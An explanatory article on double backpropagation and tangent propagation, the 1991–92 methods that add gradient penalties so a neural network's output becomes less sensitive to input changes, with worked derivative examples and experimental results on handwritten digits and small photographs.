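# Double backpropagation and tangent propagation: training neural networks to be less sensitive to their inputs

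## What does it mean to penalise a network's sensitivity to its input?

Ordinary training adjusts a neural network until its outputs match the right answers on a set of examples. Double backpropagation and tangent propagation, which date from 1991 and 1992, also train the network so that a small change to each example's input makes little difference to the network's output or error. Both add a gradient penalty, a term in the training objective that grows with the size of a derivative taken with respect to the input. Double backpropagation penalises sensitivity to input changes in every direction, while tangent propagation penalises it only in directions the designer picks, such as the direction in which an image starts to change when rotated.

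Double backpropagation came first. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori, 2017) traces it to a paper that Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun gave at a neural-network conference in Seattle in July 1991. They presented the method that autumn at a signal-processing workshop in Princeton, in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (1991), and published a journal article, *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992), in November 1992. Le Cun also co-authored *Tangent Prop* (Simard, Victorri and colleagues), which presented tangent propagation at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference in Denver, held from 2 to 5 December 1991 (dblp, *NIPS 1991*).

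### A network and its two gradients

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Flake and Pearlmutter, in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights*, write it as y = f(x, w), where x is the input, w is the weights and y is the output. For a network that reads handwritten digits, x might be the 256 grey levels of a 16 by 16 pixel image and y a list of ten scores, one per digit. A loss L measures how far y is from the right answer on one example, for instance by adding up the squared errors. Training changes w in small steps that lower the loss over the whole training set.

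The function consists of layers, each of which forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes every sum u through an activation function. The bend in the activation functions matters because straight lines would reduce the whole network to a single linear map. Tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. A unit whose sum lies far out on a flat end is called saturated. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is max(u, 0). As *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains, its derivative is 0 for a negative sum and 1 for a positive one, so it is piecewise linear, with a sharp corner at zero. GELU, which is common in recent language models, has nearly the same shape as ReLU but rounds off the corner, so its slope varies smoothly.

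Backpropagation is the standard way to compute how the loss depends on a network's weights. The forward pass computes the layers in order, from the input to the loss, and stores the intermediate values. The backward pass goes from the loss towards the input, multiplying by each layer's derivatives. *Invariant backpropagation* (2015) describes this chain of multiplications as ending in the derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, with the derivatives with respect to the weights computed along the way. Ordinary training uses only the weight derivatives.

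So one backward pass can compute two gradients. The weight gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, and it is used to improve the network. The input gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed, and it measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in that input. For example, consider a network with one weight, f(x, w) = wx, and the loss L = ½(wx − t)² for a target t. If x = 2, w = 3 and t = 5, the output is 6 and the error is 1. The weight gradient is then (wx − t)x = 2, and the input gradient is (wx − t)w = 3. Raising the weight by 0.01 therefore adds about 0.02 to the loss, and raising the input by 0.01 adds about 0.03.

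Training with a penalty on the input gradient requires the rate at which that gradient changes with w, because training can only change w. This rate is the mixed second derivative ∂²L/∂w∂x, obtained by differentiating L once in x and once in w. In the example it equals 2wx − t = 7. If the penalty is half the square of the input gradient, it equals 3²/2 = 4.5, and its derivative with respect to w is 3 × 7 = 21. A real network has one mixed derivative for every pair of an input component and a weight, so 256 inputs and 1,000 weights give 256,000 of them for each training example.

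### Jacobians, directions and norms

The loss is a single number, but a network usually has several outputs. The Jacobian is a table with one row per output and one column per input component. Each cell contains the derivative of that row's output with respect to that column's input component. For f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + 2x₂, 3x₁), the rows are (1, 2) and (3, 0).

Often we care about only one kind of change to the input. The directional derivative is the rate at which the output changes as the input starts to move along a chosen vector v. For a function with several outputs, *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) defines it as the vector containing each output's rate of change. Multiplying the Jacobian by v gives this vector. Along v = (1, 1), the function above has the directional derivative (3, 3). Tangent propagation uses directional derivatives.

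A penalty has to be one number, and a norm turns a vector into one. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the components, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. For the vector (3, −4), the L1 norm is 7 and the L2 norm is 5. The relevant norm depends on how the input may be disturbed. Suppose that (3, −4) is an input gradient. If the input may move a distance of 0.01 in any direction, the loss can rise by about 0.05, which is 0.01 times the L2 norm. If each component may instead shift separately by up to 0.01, the loss can rise by about 0.07, which is 0.01 times the L1 norm. The Frobenius norm is a counterpart of the L2 norm for matrices, and equals the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. For the Jacobian above it is √14, or about 3.7.

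### Handwritten digits and the problem of generalisation

The inventors of both methods wanted better generalisation, meaning good performance on examples not used in training. Most of them worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, where the test case was handwriting. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* describes a network that Le Cun, Boser and colleagues built in 1989 to read postal codes from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. They trained it on 7,291 handwritten and 2,549 printed digits. After 30 passes through the training set, which took about three days on a Sun workstation, the network misread 1.1% of the training digits and 3.4% of those in a separate test set. A method for better generalisation is meant to close the gap between those two error rates.

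With few examples the gap tends to widen, because a flexible network can fit the training set in many ways, most of which give wrong answers on other inputs. Le Cun and his co-authors tried to reduce this overfitting through the network's architecture, by making many connections share the same weight, which left 2,578 free parameters for 98,442 connections. *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, another Bell Labs paper of the period, describes a trade-off in which less capacity means less overfitting but usually more error on the training set. In their first experiment, Simard and colleagues deliberately used little data, training on as few as 10 of their 480 digits.

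A regulariser attacks the same problem through the training procedure. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, in *Regularization for Deep Learning*, a chapter of their textbook, use the word for any change to a learning algorithm that aims to lower the error on new data, even at the price of more error on the training data. Gradient penalties are regularisers in this sense. The most familiar one is weight decay, which adds to the loss a term proportional to the sum of the squared weights:

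L + ½λ(w₁² + w₂² + …)

The constant λ sets the strength of the extra term. At every training step, this term shrinks each weight towards zero in proportion to its size, so a weight stays large only if the updates that fit the data keep offsetting the shrinkage.

Krogh and Hertz explained why weight decay helps in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, a paper from the same Denver meeting as tangent propagation. They proved that when the training examples leave part of a linear network's weight vector undetermined, weight decay removes that part and so selects the smallest solution that fits. They also proved that, with the right λ, it suppresses some of the influence of random errors in the training targets. For networks with hidden layers, their argument relied on an approximation near a solution, but weight decay also clearly reduced error on unseen words in a trial on NetTalk,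 a task of turning English text into speech sounds.

### Why small slopes are not the same as small weights

Weight decay was already available and took almost no computation, so a penalty on slopes needs a separate justification. The two penalties are related. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, recommend small weights because large ones tend to make the output jump when the input barely changes. In a network with a single linear layer, the Jacobian is the weight matrix, as Varga and colleagues point out, so penalising its squared Frobenius norm is the same as weight decay.

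Nonlinear activation functions break the equivalence. For example, a unit that computes tanh(wx) has slope w(1 − tanh²(wx)) with respect to x. With w = 10 and x = 1, the unit is saturated and the slope is about 0.00000008. With w = 0.5 and the same x, the slope is about 0.39, nearly five million times as steep, yet the weight-decay term is 400 times smaller. Flake and Pearlmutter attribute weight decay's potentially poor performance in nonlinear networks to this mismatch, and they value double backpropagation because it acts on the derivatives themselves.

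For each unit, a recent regulariser, *DREG* (2026), multiplies the squared slope of the activation function by the squared L2 norm of the unit's incoming weights. It then sums these products within each layer and averages the sums across layers. If the activation slope were always 1, as in a linear network, only a form of weight decay would remain.

The saturated unit also shows a weakness in slope penalties. It is almost perfectly flat at x = 1, but its slope at x = 0 is 10. A network could similarly satisfy the penalty at every training example and still change abruptly between them, in which case the penalty would not help it generalise. Varga and colleagues tested this on a toy problem, using 100 noisy samples of the curve sin(5x) and a close relative of double backpropagation's penalty. As they strengthened the penalty, the learned curve became smoother everywhere, including between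 the samples. The network was capable of abrupt changes, since it could fit pairs of points only 0.001 apart when trained to do so, but gradient descent did not find such solutions under the penalty. One curve in one dimension is weak evidence about large networks, but it suggests that the problem matters less in practice than in theory.

They also compared the two regularisers directly, using 2,000 training images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each figure is an average over ten runs, measured on 10,000 test images.

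| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither regulariser | 97.25% |
| Weight decay | 97.40% |
| Double backpropagation | 97.95% |
| Both | 97.92% |

Weight decay gained 0.15 of a percentage point, no more than the typical spread between runs. Double backpropagation gained 0.70, and adding weight decay to it gave no further gain. The task is small and similar to those Drucker and Le Cun designed the method for, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other problems.

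Drucker and Le Cun reported in 1992 that double backpropagation produced smaller weights than ordinary training, so the units operated more often in the linear, unsaturated part of their range. Saturating the units could also have reduced the penalty, but in their networks this mostly did not happen. In the experiments of Varga and colleagues, a stronger penalty also led to smaller weights without weight decay, but with weight decay it led to larger ones, up to the point where accuracy collapsed. A network can evidently become less sensitive to its input while its weights grow, so penalising sensitivity is not equivalent to weight decay.

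### A later concern: adversarial examples

Much of the recent interest in gradient penalties concerns security, which was not the aim in 1991. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that are perturbed during training to raise its loss. Goodfellow (2018) dates the term "adversarial examples" to a paper from late 2013, with related work by Battista Biggio and colleagues earlier that year, about two decades after Drucker and Le Cun's first papers.

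## How does double backpropagation work, and what did it achieve in 1992?

To make a network's output less sensitive to its input, Drucker and Le Cun took the error that backpropagation already minimises, which they called the normal energy term, and added a second term that depends on the Jacobian. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, writes the resulting objective for one training example as

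L + λ‖∇ₓL‖²

where L is the ordinary loss, ∇ₓL is the input gradient and the double bars stand for the L2 norm. An input gradient of (3, −4), whose norm is 5, therefore adds 25λ to the loss. As in weight decay, λ sets the strength of the penalty.

### Backpropagating through a backward pass

Each training step has to find out how this sum changes with the weights. For the first term, ordinary backpropagation is enough. For the penalty, the computation goes as follows:

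1. The forward pass computes the loss.
2. The backward pass continues beyond the first layer's weights, where ordinary training can stop, to the input itself, and so produces ∇ₓL. Squaring and adding its components gives the penalty.
3. A second backpropagation starts at the penalty, runs back through the operations of step 2 and then through those of step 1, and collects derivatives with respect to the weights on the way.

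Step 3 is possible because a backward pass is a series of multiplications and additions, which we can differentiate. Etmann describes the first two passes together as the forward pass of a single network with twice the depth. This longer network takes x as input and outputs the penalty, and step 3 is ordinary backpropagation through it. Etmann credits Drucker and Le Cun with this observation, although their 1992 formulas covered only networks with one hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output).

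The second half of the longer network reuses values from the first half, rather than forming a simple chain with it. The smallest example of this is the one-weight network from the previous section, with output wx and loss L = ½(wx − t)². Let x = 1, t = 1 and w = 2. The forward pass gives an output of 2 and an error of 1. The backward pass multiplies the error by w, so the input gradient is 2. The penalty is half the square of this gradient, ½ × 2² = 2, where the factor of ½ is for convenience and only rescales λ.

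Next, we work backward from the penalty. Its derivative with respect to the input gradient is the input gradient itself, 2. The input gradient is w times the error, and the error, wx − t, also depends on w. As a factor in the product, w contributes 2 × 1 = 2 to the penalty's weight gradient. Through the error, it contributes another 2 × 2 × 1 = 4, for a total of 6. Differentiating directly also gives 6, because the mixed second derivative, 2wx − t, is 3, and the input gradient is 2.

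The loss has a weight gradient of 1 at this point, so the whole objective has a weight gradient of 1 + 6λ. With λ = 0.1, gradient descent takes a step in the same direction as it would without the penalty, but 60% longer.

### Two uses of every weight, and a second derivative

Every weight in a deep network is used twice, as w is. The forward pass multiplies a layer's input by the weight matrix W, and the backward pass multiplies the derivatives from the layer above by the transpose of W. The penalty's gradient with respect to W therefore has two terms, one for each use. A bias, a constant added to a unit's weighted sum, is used only in the forward pass, so its gradient has one term.

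Double backpropagation needs both the first and second derivatives of the activation function, while ordinary backpropagation needs only the first. When the backward pass reaches a unit with activation function g and weighted sum z, it multiplies by the slope g′(z). Changing a weight changes z, which changes this slope at the rate g″(z).

An artificial example makes the contributions visible. Suppose that a network multiplies its input x by a weight a, squares the result and multiplies that by a weight b. Nobody would choose squaring as an activation function, but it has the simple derivatives g′(z) = 2z and g″(z) = 2. Let x, a and b all be 1 and the target 0. The output and the error are then both 1. The backward pass multiplies the error by b, by the slope 2z = 2 and by a, which gives an input gradient of 2 and a penalty of ½ × 2² = 2. The penalty's derivative with respect to a is 16, and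 it has these parts:

| How a affects the penalty | Contribution |
|---|---|
| As a factor in the backward pass | 4 |
| Through the slope 2z, by way of g″ | 4 |
| Through the error | 8 |

We can check the total by setting x = b = 1 and the target to 0. The penalty then simplifies to 2a⁸, whose derivative at a = 1 is 16. A program that ignored g″ would get 12. For ReLU, g″ is zero everywhere except at the corner, so the g″ term disappears.

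### The penalty fades as the network learns

When w = 1 in the one-weight network, the output equals the target, so the error, the input gradient and the penalty are all zero. But the output still has a slope of 1, so raising the input by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01. The penalty is zero despite this slope because squared error is flat at its minimum, so moving the output slightly away from the target hardly changes the loss. Increasing λ makes no difference, since w = 1 already minimizes both the error and the penalty.

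This happens in every network trained on squared error. By the chain rule, the input gradient of ½‖f(x) − t‖² is

∇ₓL = Jᵀ(f(x) − t)

where J is the Jacobian of the outputs and Jᵀ is its transpose. The penalty is small if the network is insensitive to its input, and it is also small if the network has fitted the example, however steep the outputs are there. Drucker and Le Cun's aim concerned the outputs, so a penalty on the loss is only a proxy for it.

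All networks that fit the training set exactly therefore have the same total objective, zero. If training ends with such a fit, the penalty can have affected only the path the weights took to reach it. The penalty has a lasting effect when some error remains, for example because the targets contain mistakes or the network is too small to fit everything. Some error remained in networks of the period, including the postal-code reader that Le Cun's group built.

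Most modern classifiers are trained on a different loss, cross-entropy. The network gives each class a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right class. Varga and colleagues proved that the input gradient for this loss is Jᵀ(p − t), where J is the Jacobian of the logits, p is the vector of probabilities, and t has a 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The error p − t never reaches zero, but it becomes tiny as the probability of the right class approaches 1.

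The penalty can shrink as a classifier becomes more confident, even if its logits become steeper. For example, suppose a two-class classifier's logit for the right class, relative to the other, is sx. At x = 1 with s = 2, the right class gets a probability of 0.88, and the input gradient has a size of 2 × 0.12, or about 0.24. Raising s to 10 makes the logit five times as steep, but the probability rises to 0.99995 and the input gradient falls to about 0.00045, roughly 500 times smaller.

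Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, recommend a large λ for the original energy loss, where the penalty has little effect once the network classifies well. In one comparison on 2,000 MNIST digits, Varga and colleagues found that the best λ was 50 for double backpropagation and 0.03 for a penalty on the slopes of the logits. The two penalties are on different scales, so the ratio means little, but a fading penalty would need a large λ.

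A large λ also causes problems early in training, when the errors are still big. In another of their MNIST experiments, accuracy collapsed once λ passed about 20. They concluded that double backpropagation needs careful tuning so that the penalty fades neither too quickly nor too slowly.

### Penalising the whole Jacobian instead

The obvious alternative is to penalise the outputs' slopes directly, through the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. This penalty remains even when the error is zero. For the one-weight network with x = t = 1, the Jacobian is just w, and the objective becomes ½(w − 1)² + ½λw². Its minimum is at w = 1/(1 + λ), so λ = 1 halves the slope of the output and leaves an error of one half. The designer trades accuracy on the training set for a flatter function, whereas double backpropagation would have left w at 1.

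Training with noise, like the Jacobian penalty, still affects examples that the network has already fitted. If we add a small random number with mean zero and variance σ² to the input of the one-weight network when w = 1, the average loss is ½σ², because the output moves with the input even though the fit is perfect. Flake and Pearlmutter describe double backpropagation as in many ways a combination of weight decay and training with noise, since it penalises slopes explicitly and needs no random sampling. The comparison is helpful while the errors are large, but double backpropagation, unlike noise, has no effect on an example once the network has fitted it.

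However, double backpropagation takes much less computation than penalizing the Jacobian. The Jacobian has one row per output, and each row needs its own backward pass, so with C outputs the work on the penalty grows by roughly a factor of C. The loss is a single number, so its gradient needs only one backward pass, most of which ordinary training already computes. Etmann points out that double backpropagation can use the same intermediate values for both the loss and the penalty, which is not possible with the other penalties.

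Double backpropagation saves computation by using only one combination of the Jacobian's rows. Suppose a network has two outputs and its error on some example is (1, 0). Then Jᵀ(f(x) − t) is the first row of the Jacobian, so the second output adds nothing to the penalty, however steep it is at that input.

Varga and colleagues proposed spectral regularisation (SpectReg), which weights the logits by random numbers, drawn afresh each time, and penalises the input gradient of their weighted sum. Computing this gradient takes a single backward pass, and averaged over the random draws, the penalty is proportional to the squared Frobenius norm of the whole logit Jacobian. Unlike double backpropagation, which needs a label to compute the loss, SpectReg could be applied to unlabelled examples. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* also presents an efficient way to penalise the Jacobian,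 and this penalty widens the margin between inputs and the boundary where the classification changes.

Varga and colleagues compared double backpropagation with SpectReg on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes. They used 200 training images per class and averaged the test accuracy over ten runs.

| Data | No gradient penalty | Double backpropagation | SpectReg |
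|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.39% | 97.89% | 97.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.63% | 57.45% | 59.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.56% | 48.72% | 52.49% |

Double backpropagation was slightly better on digits and clearly worse on photographs. Varga and colleagues suspect that the fading penalty caused the worse results, because it makes λ hard to set. Results on photographs also varied a lot between runs, and they suggest that controlling only one combination of rows may make the method more sensitive to the choice of training images. But the baseline varied just as much. On CIFAR-100 both had a standard deviation of nearly three percentage points, so the apparent loss of 0.84 points is weak evidence that the method hurts performance.

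Their 2017 preprint also reports a contrary result on the full CIFAR-10 training set, enlarged with shifted and mirrored copies. They tried seven values of λ for each method. Double backpropagation beat the 93.71% baseline at six of them and reached 94.14%, while SpectReg reached at most 93.74%. They ran each setting only once, so the exact ranking is unreliable. Still, the result suggests that double backpropagation can be tuned, and its weakness on photographs may be limited to small training sets.

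Fading may even be an advantage, because a penalty weighted by the error acts mostly on examples that the network still gets wrong or is unsure about. This could explain why double backpropagation scored 97.89% on MNIST, while penalising the full Jacobian gave 97.76% for the logits and 97.63% for the probabilities on the same 2,000 digits. Both full-Jacobian penalties also require far more computation.

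### What Drucker and Le Cun found

The 1991 workshop paper applied double backpropagation to character recognition and reported better generalisation. According to the abstract of the 1992 journal article, Drucker and Le Cun obtained a significant improvement with different architectures and test sets. The improvement was especially marked for architectures that already performed very well with ordinary backpropagation.

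The best architectures gained the most, which is surprising. A regulariser might be expected to help badly designed networks most, because they have more overfitting to remove. The result suggests that the penalty contributed something good design had not already supplied. The abstract gives no error rates, so we cannot tell from it whether the gain was large enough to justify the extra computation.

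According to Varga and colleagues, Drucker and Le Cun tested double backpropagation only on small networks with two hidden layers, because computers were slow and there was no software to work out the derivatives. Drucker and Le Cun had to derive them by hand, which is tedious when every weight appears twice and every activation function needs a second derivative.

A single tanh unit shows roughly why double backpropagation gave Drucker and Le Cun smaller weights and less saturation. If the unit has one input x with weight a, and the rest of the network is fixed, its contribution to the input gradient is proportional to its slope, a(1 − tanh²(ax)). As a grows from zero, the slope rises until ax is about 0.77, then falls as the unit saturates.

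If a unit's weight is smaller than its value at this peak, gradient descent on the penalty shrinks the weight, which keeps the unit in its linear range. If the weight is larger, gradient descent increases it and saturates the unit further. When training starts from small weights, most units begin below the peak, so the penalty should have the effect that Drucker and Le Cun observed. This explains only the tendency, because in a real network the errors and the other weights change at the same time. It also suggests that the result could depend on the initial weights.

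The nearest modern equivalent of the 1992 experiments is another MNIST test by Varga and colleagues, since it also uses handwritten digits and a descendant of Le Cun's own digit-reading networks. With 2,000 training images again, double backpropagation raised test accuracy from 96.99% to 97.56%, which removes about a fifth of the errors. Dropout, a popular regulariser that randomly switches off units during training, reached 97.29% alone and 97.98% with double backpropagation. The advantage of double backpropagation shrank as they added training data but remained at 20,000 images, and at every size they tried the method did better than the other regularisers in the comparison.

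## How does tangent propagation penalise only chosen directions?

Double backpropagation discourages sensitivity in every direction, but a digit recogniser must stay sensitive in some. Closing two small gaps turns a 3 into an 8, whereas a slight shift or rotation leaves it a 3. Tangent propagation lets the designer use this knowledge in training by penalising the slopes of the network's outputs only along a few chosen directions for each image.

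### Making a tangent vector

We can treat a 16 by 16 pixel image as a point in a space of 256 dimensions, one for each grey level. If we rotate the image gradually, the point moves along a curve, and the tangent vector is the direction in which it sets off. Simard and colleagues compute the tangent vector for a rotation in three steps:

1. Smooth the image, so that grey levels change gradually from one pixel to the next.
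2. Rotate the smoothed image by a small angle α, interpolating to find the grey level at each pixel's new position.
3. Subtract the smoothed original, pixel by pixel, and divide by α.

The result has one entry per pixel, namely the rate at which that pixel's grey level changes with the angle. In symbols, if s(α, x) is the image x transformed by an amount α, and s(0, x) = x, the tangent vector is

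t = ∂s(α, x)/∂α at α = 0, or approximately (s(α, x) − x)/α

Suppose a row of five pixels across a pen stroke has grey levels 0, 2, 6, 2, 0, and we shift the row to the right by a tenth of a pixel. With linear interpolation, each pixel keeps nine tenths of its grey level and takes one tenth of its left neighbour's, which gives 0, 1.8, 5.6, 2.4, 0.2. Subtracting the original and dividing by 0.1 gives the tangent vector (0, −2, −4, 4, 2), which is negative where the stroke is leaving and positive where it is arriving.

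Adding a small multiple of t to the image makes the digit look slightly rotated. The approximation gets worse as the multiple grows, because the true curve traced by rotating the image bends. Even a plain shift follows a very crooked path in pixel space. Simard, Le Cun and colleagues (1998) point out in *Transformation invariance in pattern recognition* that when an 8 moves upward, some pixels switch between black and white several times. A digit recogniser should only be locally invariant anyway, since a 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9.

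Smoothing the images extends the range over which the approximation holds. The 1998 chapter recommends a Gaussian (bell-shaped) blur, as wide as possible without hiding the features that distinguish the digits. Simard and colleagues got the best results on 16 by 16 pixel digits with a standard deviation of one pixel. More blur closed the lower loop of some 5s, which were then confused with 6s. These results come from tangent distance, a related method that uses tangent vectors to compare images directly, without training a network.

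A Gaussian blur also makes the rotation and subtraction unnecessary. The slope of a Gaussian has an exact formula, so filtering the original image with the Gaussian's horizontal and vertical slopes gives the corresponding slopes of the blurred image. At a pixel with coordinates (x, y), measured from the centre, the tangent vector for a rotation is y times the horizontal slope minus x times the vertical slope.

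### The penalty on a directional derivative

For each tangent vector tᵢ, the designer chooses a desired value kᵢ for the directional derivative J tᵢ, where J is the Jacobian of the outputs. Training then minimises

L + λ Σᵢ ‖kᵢ − J tᵢ‖²

For invariance, every kᵢ is zero. Unlike double backpropagation's penalty, this one does not fade as the errors shrink, because it acts on the slopes of the outputs rather than the slope of the loss.

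A linear function of two inputs shows that the penalty is selective. Let f = w·x with w = (3, 1), and suppose that the output should not change along t = (1, −1). The derivative along t is w·t = 3 − 1 = 2. The penalty ½(w·t)² has gradient (w·t)t = (2, −2) with respect to w, so a gradient-descent step of size ½ subtracts (1, −1) from the weights and leaves w = (2, 2). The derivative along t is now 0, while the derivative along (1, 1) is still 4.

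A penalty on all directions would be ½‖w‖², whose gradient is w itself. The same step then halves both weights:

| Weights | Slope along (1, −1) | Slope along (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the step, (3, 1) | 2 | 4 |
| After penalising only (1, −1), (2, 2) | 0 | 4 |
| After penalising all directions, (1.5, 0.5) | 1 | 2 |

Further steps on the all-directions penalty would shrink the weights towards zero, so only the ordinary loss could keep the function from becoming constant. The tangent penalty is already zero, so further steps on it would not change the weights. For a digit with 256 pixels and two tangent vectors, the tangent penalty leaves 254 independent directions unpenalised.

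### How the tangent vector travels through the network

Computing J t does not require the full Jacobian. Simard and colleagues send the tangent vector forward through a linearised copy of the network. The copy has the same weights, but where the original applies its activation function σ to a weighted sum a, the copy multiplies by the slope σ′(a). One training step for one image and one tangent vector goes as follows:

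1. The image travels forward through the ordinary network, which stores every weighted sum a.
2. The tangent vector travels forward through the linearised copy. Each layer multiplies it by the weight matrix and then by the slopes σ′(a), and at the output it has become J t.
3. The gap between J t and its desired value travels backward through the linearised copy.
4. The ordinary error travels backward through the ordinary network. At each unit the algorithm adds a term containing σ″(a), as double backpropagation does.
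5. Each weight's update combines what the two backward passes computed for it, since both networks share the weight.

We can compare this with double backpropagation on the squaring network from the previous section, whose output is b(ax)², with x, a and b all equal to 1. The input is a single number, so we take t = 1. The linearised copy multiplies t by a, by the slope 2 and by b, which gives 2. With a desired value of zero, the penalty is ½ × 2² = 2, the same as before, but its derivative with respect to a is 8 instead of 16. Of the 8, 4 comes from multiplying by a in the tangent's forward pass and 4 from a's effect on the slope. The other 8 in double backpropagation came through the error, which the tangent penalty does not depend on.

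During training, each tangent vector requires one extra forward and backward pass per image, but the method doesn't slow down the finished network. Flake and Pearlmutter later generalised the procedure to other functions of the Jacobian and called it J-prop.

*Training system for neural networks*, a patent on the method by Denker, LeCun and colleagues, also describes a version without derivatives. Two networks share weights; one processes the original image and the other a slightly transformed copy. The penalty measures how far the difference between their outputs is from the desired difference. This version is easier to build, though its numerical properties differ. It also needs less prior knowledge, because the designer only has to know how the right answer changes between two points.

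### Why invariance to small transformations carries over to their combinations

A designer who wants invariance to small shifts in every direction needs only two tangent vectors. If t₁ is the tangent vector for a shift to the right and t₂ the one for a shift upward, moving the image by a small h to the right and v upward changes it by about h t₁ + v t₂. The output then changes by about

J(h t₁ + v t₂) = h J t₁ + v J t₂

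which is zero if J t₁ and J t₂ are both zero. The equation is ordinary matrix algebra. The claim that the two changes to the image simply add up comes from the theory of Lie groups, which deals with continuous families of transformations. It holds for small, smooth transformations, where the error is of second order: halving both shifts divides it by about four.

Denker and colleagues list six tangent vectors that together generate every small linear change of an image's coordinates. Two are for shifts, one is for rotation and one is for scaling. The last two stretch the image along one axis and squeeze it along the perpendicular one, either along the horizontal and vertical or along the diagonals. Other changes are combinations of these six. For example, rotation about an off-centre point is a rotation about the centre plus a shift. The 1998 chapter adds a seventh tangent vector for the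 thickness of the stroke, which varies with the pressure on the pen.

The five-pixel row shows why smoothness matters. A shift of 0.1 to the right lowers the middle pixel from 6 to 5.6, and so does a shift of 0.1 to the left, because both neighbours are lighter. Adding the two changes gives a predicted fall of 0.8, although the two shifts cancel out. The error arises because linear interpolation has a slope that jumps at every pixel. Simard and colleagues knew about the jump but considered it harmless in practice, and advised the user to pick either slope.

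Combining transformations can cause problems. Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, used image gradients to predict how small joint rotations and shifts would change a trained classifier's margin, the gap between its scores for two classes. On 96 CIFAR-10 photographs, accounting for the interaction between the transformations gave about 40% less prediction error than adding up separately corrected responses. With bicubic interpolation, which is smoother, the first-order effect of the jumps largely disappeared. They did not train anything with tangent propagation, so the effect on that method is unknown, but their result supports the Gaussian blur over the shortcut.

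### Two small experiments

The obvious alternative to tangent vectors is to train on distorted copies of each image. Simard and colleagues had two objections. The user has to choose how large the distortions are and how many copies to make. More seriously, a slightly rotated 3 is almost the same as the original, so each copy costs as much computation as a new digit while adding very little information. They expected a direct penalty on the derivative to teach the same invariance faster. (The two approaches are closely related mathematically.)

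Their first experiment compared tangent propagation with ordinary backpropagation, not with training on distorted copies. It used 480 black-and-white handwritten digits, blurred with a standard deviation of half a pixel. The test set contained 160 of these digits, and the training sets contained 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 of the others. The network had two hidden layers and 1,060 free parameters, shared among 5,194 connections. Each training digit had two tangent vectors, one for horizontal shifts and one for vertical shifts.

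Simard and colleagues present the outcome as an advantage for tangent propagation, but they published the error rates only as a graph. The test set was also so small that one misclassified digit changes the error rate by 0.6 percentage points. The task was easy, since the digits were linearly separable and a network without hidden layers could have told them apart. The researchers also ran experiments with all six coordinate transformations but gave no results.

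The second experiment compared tangent propagation with training on distorted copies. A network with one input, 20 hidden units and one output had to learn a function with three plateaus. The distorted-copies version used several training points on each plateau, while the tangent version used a single point per plateau with a desired derivative of zero.

| | Distorted copies | Tangent propagation |
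|---|---|---|
| Sweeps through the training set until performance was stable | 8,000 | 1,300 |
| Forward propagations per sweep | 9 | 6 |
| Total forward propagations | 72,000 | 7,800 |

The six propagations are one ordinary pass and one tangent pass for each of the three points. Dividing the totals gives a ratio of 9.2, which Simard and colleagues round to a speed-up of about 10. Most of the gain came from needing fewer sweeps, and less computation per sweep contributed only a factor of 1.5.

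The researchers had tuned both methods close to optimal and measured both on the points that the distorted-copies version trained on, so the comparison did not favour tangent propagation. They explain the result by noting that λ can be very large in this task. With distorted copies, the only way to strengthen the invariance is to distort more, but large distortions move the input off the plateau to where the right answer changes. Small distortions have a weak effect. If the output should be the same at a point 0.1 away from the original but the function has a slope of 1, the squared error is only 0.01, and this error does little to push training to remove the slope.

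The size of the speed-up probably does not carry over to images. The function has one input, so there is only one direction to flatten, whereas an image may have six or seven tangent vectors, each of which needs its own passes.

### Network capacity and interleaving

By 1998 there was little further experimental evidence, and Simard and colleagues acknowledged that few people had tried the method. They did give two pieces of practical advice.

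The first is to use a large network. Invariance is a very strong constraint, and a network without spare capacity gets no benefit from it. In the two-input example, flatness along (1, −1) forces the two weights to be equal. Requiring flatness along (1, 1) as well would force both to zero, making the output the same for every input. A similar problem can arise for a linear output with 256 weights, trained on 100 digits with two tangent vectors each. The tangent vectors can impose up to 200 conditions, which would leave only 56 free weights to fit 100 targets. Hidden layers help because they let the Jacobian differ from one digit to the next.

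The second is to interleave the tangent vectors with the images. If every image has three tangent vectors, the training procedure can process image 1 and its first tangent vector, then image 2 and its second, then image 3 and its third, then image 4 and its first again. Each image then needs two forward and two backward passes per sweep instead of four of each. Successive updates are also less alike than if all three tangent vectors of an image came in a row, and Simard and colleagues report that learning converges faster. Interleaving makes sense only if the weights change after every example, rather than once per sweep.

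### Learning the tangent vectors from data

Tangent propagation as designed in 1991 requires someone to know which transformations leave the correct label unchanged. This is easy for digits and much harder for, say, news articles. In *The Manifold Tangent Classifier* (2011), Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues extracted the directions from the data instead.

Rifai and colleagues started with a contractive auto-encoder, a network that compresses each input into an internal code and reconstructs the input from it, with a penalty on the squared Frobenius norm of the code's Jacobian. The penalty reduces the code's sensitivity to all changes in the input, but accurate reconstruction requires similar training examples to have different codes. The code therefore remains sensitive mainly to the directions in which real data vary. A singular value decomposition of the Jacobian ranks input directions by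 how strongly the code responds to them. Rifai and colleagues used the leading directions at each example as its tangent vectors, added an output layer and trained the whole network as a classifier with the tangent propagation penalty.

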